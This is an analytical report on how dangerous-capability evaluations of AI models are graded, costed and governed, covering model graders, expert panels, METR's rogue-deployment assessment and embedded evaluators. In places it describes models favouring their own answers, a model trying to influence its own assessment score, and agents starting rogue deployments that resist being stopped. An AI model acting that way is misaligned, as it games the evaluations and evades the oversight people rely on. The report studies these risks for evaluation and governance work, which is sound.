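For GDPval, the test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader to choose between a model's work and a professional's. The grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement was about 50%, the grader's agreement was 15.7 points above chance and the experts' was 20.8 points above, so the grader's margin was about a quarter smaller.

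In a simple model where each comparison has a right answer and graders err independently, two experts who agree 70.8% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time, and the automatic grader about 74%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Running the automatic grader three times would improve accuracy much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

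The grader, which runs on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts when it marked the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for example when a task required internet access or a program in a language other than Python. OpenAI offers the grader to the public but still recommends grading by human experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

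### Combining model and expert grades

An assessor doesn't have to choose one or the other. The model grader can mark a large number of answers, and experts can mark a small random sample that the model grader marks too. The sample shows how far the model grader is off on average, and the assessor corrects for it:

estimate = average model grade + average of (expert grade − model grade) in the sample

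If the model grader passes 60% of answers, and experts pass 25 percentage points fewer than it does in the sample they also grade, the estimated pass rate is 35%. If the grader is too lenient by the same amount on every answer, this correction removes the whole error. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the error varies from answer to answer.

Suppose the model grader marks 500 answers, and both it and an expert mark 50 others. The standard error of the estimate is then

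√(V_m / 500 + V_d / 50)

where V_m is the variance of the model's grades and V_d is the variance of the difference between the two graders. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, a 60% pass rate gives V_m = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If experts overturn 25 in 100 grades, all of them passes, V_d = 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875. The standard error is √(0.00048 + 0.00375), or 6.5 percentage points. The 50 expert grades alone would give √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or 6.7 points.

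| | Experts overturn 25 in 100 | Experts overturn 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader's pass rate | 60% | 40% |
| Experts' pass rate | 35% | 35% |
| Standard error, 50 expert grades alone | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Standard error, combined estimate | 6.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Expert grades that would do as well alone | 54 | 159 |

Adding 500 grades from the worse model grader is worth about four more expert grades. Adding 500 from the better one is worth 109 more expert grades, which would take 436 hours at four hours each and cost $65,400 at $150 an hour. Collecting more grades from the worse grader would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only bring the error down to 6.1 points.

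Combining the model's grades with the experts' can even increase the standard error. If the 25 overturned grades were 20 passes and 5 failures, the standard error would be 7.1 points, more than with the experts alone. The assessor can avoid this by giving the model's grades less weight in both parts of the formula. At half weight, the error falls to 5.9 points in this case and to 5.5 in the case where experts overturned only passes. The best weight depends on how closely the model and the experts agree, which the assessor has to estimate from the sample.

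The saving also depends on the cost of producing the answers. A written protocol costs little to generate and, by RAND's figures, less than a cent to grade. A PaperBench attempt costs about $400 to run and $66 for a model to grade, so 500 extra attempts would cost $233,000. An expert who spent 20 hours grading an attempt would cost $3,000. If experts overturned 5% of the model's grades, the combined method would cost about $406,000, compared with $541,000 for the 159 expert-graded attempts needed to get the same precision. If they overturned 25%, the combined method would still cost about $406,000, but 54 expert-graded attempts would give the same precision for $184,000.

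For written plans, the method would ease the shortage of experts and time. Fifty gradings at four hours each take 200 hours, which six experts could finish in a six-day testing window. The full 1,200 hours in the earlier example would require 34 experts. Each new model needs its own sample, though. If an assessor reused the 25-point correction from one model when the grader was only 10 points too lenient with the next, the estimate would be 15 points too low, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

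### Workable answers that the grader rejects

Laboratory tasks usually have several good solutions, and a rubric may not list them all. Pencharz and colleagues warn that the grader will wrongly give a low score to an answer that uses a valid approach missing from the rubric. This error is worse for an inability argument than the leniency in the petunia case, because it hides an ability the model has.

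AISI's check would not catch a grader that rejects valid approaches, since the experts see only answers that the grader scored 5 or more. To find such errors, an assessor has to include rejected answers in the sample and let experts depart from the rubric. Experts who applied the rubric as strictly as those in the petunia check would reject the same valid approaches as the grader.

Even a good sample may not be large enough when successes are rare. Suppose the grader passes 10 of 500 plans. Experts can read all 10, but 490 rejected plans remain. If they read 60 of those and found none that would work, up to 5% of the rejected plans (about 24) could still be workable, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to read about 300 and find none. A model grader therefore saves much less expert time when the assessor wants to show that a model almost never succeeds than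 when the assessor wants the model's average score.

### Mistakes that models share

The correction removes only the mistakes that experts notice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why some mistakes may escape both experts and model graders. The paper is about agents that do AI safety research, but its reasoning also applies to grading. Models that share weights, training data and training methods produce more closely correlated work than people do. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that people spot, so the remaining ones tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

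If a model learned a false claim about a virus from its training data, a grader trained on the same data might accept the claim. AISI's grader could not check facts, and even after tuning it sometimes credited an answer with information the answer did not contain. AISI's method allows graders from several model families, to avoid the bias of any one. This should reduce favouritism towards a model's own answers, but it probably helps less with a false claim in textbooks that all the families were trained on.

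An expert might recognise the claim as false, and the error would then show up in the correction. If the expert makes the same mistake, every grade will be wrong in the same direction, the agreement between model and expert will look reassuring, and only an experiment could reveal the error.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses that earlier research found in model graders, including sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a preference for longer answers. A model that pads its protocols might therefore score higher without being any more dangerous. Starace and colleagues would like to see tests in which submissions deliberately try to fool the grader. Such tests matter more for dangerous-capability assessments than for most others, because a model that recognised the assessment might try to influence its own score.

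### Starting again with each task

AISI's grades correlated strongly with those of human experts only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and the grader's instructions. Pencharz and colleagues report that little of this work carries over to a task in another scientific field, so an assessor with a good grader for a task on petunias would have to start almost from scratch for one on bacteria.

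Most of that work falls to experts. On PaperBench, each rubric took an expert several full days, and several weeks passed between reading the paper and final approval. At four eight-hour days each, 20 rubrics would take 640 hours. Checking the grader takes more of their time. If two experts each graded five answers for each of 20 tasks, as in AISI's procedure, the 200 grades would take 200 hours at one hour each, or 800 hours at four. The higher figure is two thirds of the 1,200 hours that full expert grading takes in the earlier example.

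As with any automatic test, this work is worthwhile only if assessors reuse the tasks on many models. Only a few specialists decided which requirements mattered for success and where to set the threshold for a feasible answer. Pencharz and colleagues would prefer a rubric that a larger group of experts had agreed on, so that it depended less on individual opinions. A larger group would add to the cost of every new task, and AISI had developed only a handful of long-form tasks when it published the method.

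## What funding and institutional changes would make expert judging routine?

Even when model graders do most of the marking, assessors still need experts, and they mostly recruit them separately for each model. Expert judging would become routine only if someone funded it every year and the experts were ready before each model was ready for assessment.

### Who pays

Philanthropists have already paid for tests that governments went on to use. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, requested proposals for AI agent benchmarks. The British and American AI safety institutes used some of the resulting benchmarks, including a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

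In a second call, in 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants of typically $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could do serious harm.

Some of the call's preferences suit software scoring better than expert judging, though the call did not require software. Applicants could strengthen a proposal by making their tasks compatible with widely used testing programs and by scoring on a fine or continuous scale instead of pass/fail. A panel could easily score on a finer scale with a ten-point rubric. Compatibility is harder for a panel because testing programs are designed to receive a score as soon as the run ends.

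Grants suit the one-off cost of building tasks better than the recurring cost of grading. The smallest typical grant would pay for one assessment like the earlier example, which took 1,200 hours and cost $180,000. The largest would pay for 27 such assessments if the evaluator spent nothing on building tasks, and the evaluator would need new funding after two years.

Task sets also become less useful as models improve. LAB-Bench, the biology question set, came out of the 2023 call, and by the time of the second call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories.

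Developers have far more money than donors, but some evaluators refuse their fees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the non-profit research lab is working unpaid, while OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and desk space. Refusing fees protects the evaluators' independence, but it leaves donors or taxpayers to pay any outside experts the evaluators bring in.

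Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose the experts. Five companies contributing $270,000 each would raise $1.35 million a year. No single company could end the experts' contract over a harsh verdict, but any of them could stop contributing. They would be most likely to do so just after an unwelcome result, so the law would probably need to require contributions.

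### A standing panel

With $1.35 million a year, an evaluator could hire ten experts for 900 hours each at $150 an hour. Their 9,000 hours would cover seven assessments of 1,200 hours each and leave 600 hours for writing 20 new tasks, using the earlier estimate of 30 hours for a task and its rubric.

Each of the seven assessments would cost about $193,000, which is 7% more than hiring graders when a model appears, but the evaluator would also get the new tasks. With only three assessments in the year, each would cost $450,000, because the experts receive their retainers whether or not there is anything to grade.

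Retainers mainly save time, but retaining ten experts doesn't save enough. At six hours of careful marking a day, ten experts need 20 working days to grade one model, which leaves no time within the 20-day benchmark to run the tasks or combine the marks. The same money buys more grading in a short window if the evaluator spreads it over more people.

| Experts on retainer | Hours each per year | Working days to grade one model | Yearly cost |
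|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 20 | $1.35 million |
| 20 | 450 | 10 | $1.35 million |
| 30 | 300 | 7 | $1.35 million |
| 40 | 225 | 5 | $1.35 million |

A larger panel is also easier to recruit, because a working virologist can spare 225 hours a year more easily than 900. But the evaluator has to vet every member, and in fields where few people are both trustworthy and independent, it may not find 40. The yearly total also doesn't show peaks in demand. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model in November 2025, and grading both at once would have taken 2,400 hours.

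One panel can't cover every danger, and separate panels for biology, chemistry and AI research would cost about $4 million a year, roughly what Mercor says it pays its experts in a day. That is a small sum for a government or a large developer, but an evaluator relying on grants of the size Open Philanthropy offered would spend most of the largest grant in the first year.

Developers have bought outside expertise for single releases. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external assessments, including tests of whether the model could plan feasible laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks, and work autonomously for long periods. With a permanent panel, the same experts would grade successive models, making the results easier to compare.

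A permanent panel would also reduce the number of people who see dangerous text. If an evaluator hired 15 new graders for each of seven models a year, up to 105 people would read working or nearly working protocols. A panel of 20 would limit this to 20 people, though each would learn a good deal more. If the material is secret by law, a government body could host the panel most easily because it can arrange clearances.

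The same familiarity makes a panel's mistakes more uniform, because people who grade together for years are likely to settle on the same views. Replacing a third of the panel each year would help, as long as departing and new members first graded some of the same work. An expert who works 900 hours a year would earn $135,000 from the panel, so whoever runs it should have no stake in the models.

### Shared tasks and rules fixed in advance

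Evaluators who each write their own long tasks pay for the same work several times. If five evaluators each spent 600 hours writing 20 tasks, they would use 3,000 hours, or $450,000 at $150 an hour. For the same money they could build a shared bank of 100 tasks, and their results would be comparable because every model would be tested on tasks from that bank.

The danger is leakage. A developer usually runs its own model for the evaluator, so the tasks pass through its computers. Suppose each assessment uses 20 tasks drawn at random from the 100, and a developer keeps a copy of everything it sees. After n assessments, it will on average have seen this share of the bank:

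1 − 0.8^n

After five assessments, that is 67%. The developer could accidentally train on those tasks, for instance if the logs ended up in a later training set. An evaluator could retire each task after one use, but the bank would then last for only five assessments. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for a milder safeguard, keeping some tasks unpublished and measuring whether models do better on the public ones.

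Setting a panel's judging rule in advance costs almost nothing. For example, the rule might be that a model crosses the threshold if more than two of its 100 plans would work. The panel's host can calculate beforehand how often such a rule would give the wrong result.

| Share of the model's plans that would work | Chance that more than 2 of 100 work | Chance that at least 1 of 100 works |
|---|---|---|
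| 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 5% | 88% | 99% |

The stricter rule, in the last column, hardly ever clears a model whose plans work 5% of the time, but it also flags most models whose plans work 1% of the time. Choosing between the two rules is again a decision about acceptable risk, not a question for biologists. Both columns assume that attempts are independent and that the panel recognises every workable plan.

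Rules written beforehand can miss a danger that nobody anticipated. If a model found a simpler route to a weapon than the one in the tasks, a panel that stuck to its rules would have to pass the model. The panel could be allowed to report such a finding anyway, provided it disclosed that it was departing from the rules.

### Letting cheap tests call in the experts

If evaluators knew which automatic results should prompt a review, experts could concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed this as an open research question, along with the more ambitious goal of predicting important capabilities from simple tests. OpenAI and AISI already use automatic results to decide when to bring in experts, although there are only a few expert verdicts for calibrating those decisions.

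In the earlier example, where automated tests flagged 80% of dangerous models and experts recognised 95% of those, the two stages together caught 76%. An evaluator can improve on this by also sending experts a random share of the models that the tests cleared. If that share is q, the proportion of dangerous models caught is

0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × q)

Suppose an evaluator receives ten models in a year and the automated tests flag four. If the evaluator picks two of the other six at random for expert assessment, q is one third and the catch rate rises to 82%. The two extra assessments would cost $360,000. Random selection also discourages a developer from preparing its model only for the automated tests, because it can't know whether experts will assess the model too. Someone outside the company would have to make the selection.

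A trigger saves no money once the tests saturate, and it delays judging because the experts can't start until the automated results are in. The delay is a few days if a panel is already on retainer. Otherwise, the evaluator would start recruiting experts in the middle of the testing window.

### Assessments on a calendar

Evaluators could assess each company at fixed intervals rather than at each release. METR (2025) proposed a plan of this kind to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. It ran the first exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

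According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going against attempts to stop it.

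METR sorted its evidence into the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's staff reached this verdict by weighing test results, company information and an exercise in which outsiders attacked a developer's safeguards from within, not by having a panel mark finished tasks. The report is therefore an expert judgement of a whole situation, and it shows that four competing companies will submit to such a judgement on a common date.

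A fixed date relieves the time pressure by letting evaluators write tasks and book experts months ahead, but it creates a different scheduling problem. Grading one model from each of four companies in the same month would take 4,800 hours, or 40 experts for 20 working days. Grading one company's model each quarter would need only ten experts at a time, but the models would then be up to nine months apart in age, and the results would be hard to compare.

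The verdicts also arrive late. METR published its report on 19 May, 13 weeks after the exercise began. If it repeated the exercise every six months at the same pace, a model finished at a random time would wait an average of three months for the next exercise and another three for the published result. That delay is too long for threats that start with public release, such as a novice getting help with a virus. The schedule is better suited to threats from a company's internal models, especially as METR tests models that the public cannot use yet.

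METR listed the weaknesses of the exercise. Companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so the public might not have known if a fifth company had joined and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although comparison would be one of the main benefits of testing them together.

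The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR planned to repeat the process in late 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise dated August to October 2026.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months and can see more than the finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that outsiders at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

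| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits; a further study of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
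| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Four extra months would give Apollo's six people 3,600 working hours, at 150 hours a month each, which is three times the grading hours in the earlier example. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it could not develop the experiments it needed before release, and four months is long enough to develop them.

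All four projects, however, concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, and the safeguards around models in training and internal use. None of them is a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company also wanted outsiders to check whether its safeguards prevent uplift in cyberattack and biology. METR's own proposal to developers includes measuring how far AI speeds up their research, a dangerous capability that experts need to judge, but the first phase at OpenAI does not include that either.

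Most of the criticism has been about access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Apollo's team may have substantive conversations with employees only if OpenAI has approved those employees or been informed beforehand. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

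OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

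Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to vet the evaluators and limit what they see. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm the power to vet. Any company would screen people before showing them its secrets, and OpenAI's screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The problem is that the company being evaluated does the screening. A government office or a neutral body could do it instead, as it would for a panel of cleared experts.

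OpenAI has partial control over what the evaluators publish. They write their own reports, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that this information can include evidence behind its conclusions, but that OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

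Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, which they cannot do with the outside tests in many system cards.

Transluce works under a stricter limit on unreleased models. It will test at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take disputes. If it found a serious problem in an internal model, the committee would know first, and the public might never know. This arrangement would not suit an inability argument, which has to persuade people before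 the model is released.

Companies also gain when assessors delay publishing their findings. OpenAI's principles for assessors give developers time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. That is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could exploit, but a verdict published after the release can't affect the decision to release.

Embedded evaluators could make expert judging easier. They could choose which versions of a model to test and run the tasks during training, so that the expert panel could start marking well before the model was finished. Biologists could read the answers on the developer's secured computers, so the text would never leave the building. Transluce will work on site with devices that OpenAI provides. The evaluators would need to collect the panel's marks directly, because otherwise the developer could see which graders were harsh and object to them next time.

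### The White House accord

OpenAI's agreements also have a political basis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

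An auditor of controls checks whether a company does what it says it does. The auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran every automated test in its framework and that its safety advisers saw the results. A company could pass such an audit without any expert having judged a model's work, because the auditor doesn't assess the choice of tests. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of Altman's own promise, though he considers the partners credible and the work valuable.

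The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring adequate time for independent evaluators, but the evaluators could spend that time on an automatic test. Neither document would make a developer that relies on quizzes change its methods.

A law could make expert judging routine by requiring a panel that the developer didn't choose to judge end-to-end work in biology before a release, and by setting a minimum time for the judging. Every company would then face the same delay, so none would fall behind its competitors by waiting. The law would be hard to draft, because a fixed number of tasks or graders might be out of date within a year, while a general duty to use "appropriate" methods would let companies return to the cheapest ones.

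According to Constantin, Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, which are structured arguments for why a company's risks are under control. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its own safety cases. Reviewing an argument takes far less labour than marking a hundred long answers, and it can challenge a developer's claims. METR (2026), for example, judged that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Yet reviewers work mainly with the evidence the developer supplies. If that evidence consists of saturated benchmarks, even a good reviewer can only conclude that the matter is unsettled, and somebody still has to commission the expert-judged tasks.

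### Work that experts can no longer judge

Money and access will not help if the experts can't follow what they are reading, and the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face came close to this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Mother Jones reports that three researchers did the work and had six days on site. At eight hours a day, each would have had to read almost 500 items an hour to see everything.

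They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time would have helped, and a four-month placement provides it. But Greenblatt also saw a lack of good methods for overseeing many agents working together, which more time would not fix.

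Harder tasks cost more to grade, even when experts can still grade them. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that take world-class experts days to complete. If each answer to such a task took ten hours to grade instead of four, 100 attempts with three graders each would take 3,000 hours and cost $450,000. The $1.35 million panel could then assess three models a year instead of seven.

A panel's host could test its graders by planting 20 protocols with a known fatal flaw among the model's answers and counting how many they caught. This would take 240 hours. If the graders caught all 20, they would probably miss fewer than 14% of such flaws. If they missed several, the host would know that their verdicts on the model were unreliable too. The planted flaws would have to be as subtle as a strong model's own mistakes, so writing them would get harder as models improved.

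A laboratory could replace some of the judging on harmless proxy tasks by carrying out the protocols. That is slow and expensive, and nobody could do it with the dangerous versions. But a few such trials each year would let the panel check its judgments against experimental results, which is a better test than whether its members agree with each other.

| Change | Cost | Time | Comparability | Disagreement | Tried? |
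|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pay for building tasks; grading costs return with each model | Tasks are ready earlier | Little effect | No effect | Yes, since 2023 |
| Standing panel of vetted experts | About 7% more per assessment if fully used | Removes recruitment from the testing window | The same people mark successive models | Steadier marks, but shared mistakes | As one-off expert reviews |
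| Shared task bank | Evaluators build tasks once | Tasks are ready earlier | Every model faces tasks from one source | Little effect | Mostly with automatic tests |
| Judging rules fixed in advance | Almost free | No effect | Harder to adjust the verdict afterwards | Settles the threshold before grading | Mostly with automatic scores |
| Automatic tests that trigger expert review | Fewer reviews until the tests saturate | Experts start later | Little effect | No effect | At OpenAI and AISI |
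| Assessments on a calendar | No saving | Experts can plan months ahead, but verdicts come late | Possible, though METR avoided comparing companies | No effect | By METR in 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Donors pay if evaluators refuse fees | Weeks or months of access | Terms differ between evaluators | No effect | At OpenAI, for alignment and monitoring |
| Accord or law | A law could make developers pay | A law could set a minimum window | A law could set a common standard | No effect | Voluntary accord, with no duty to use expert-judged tasks |
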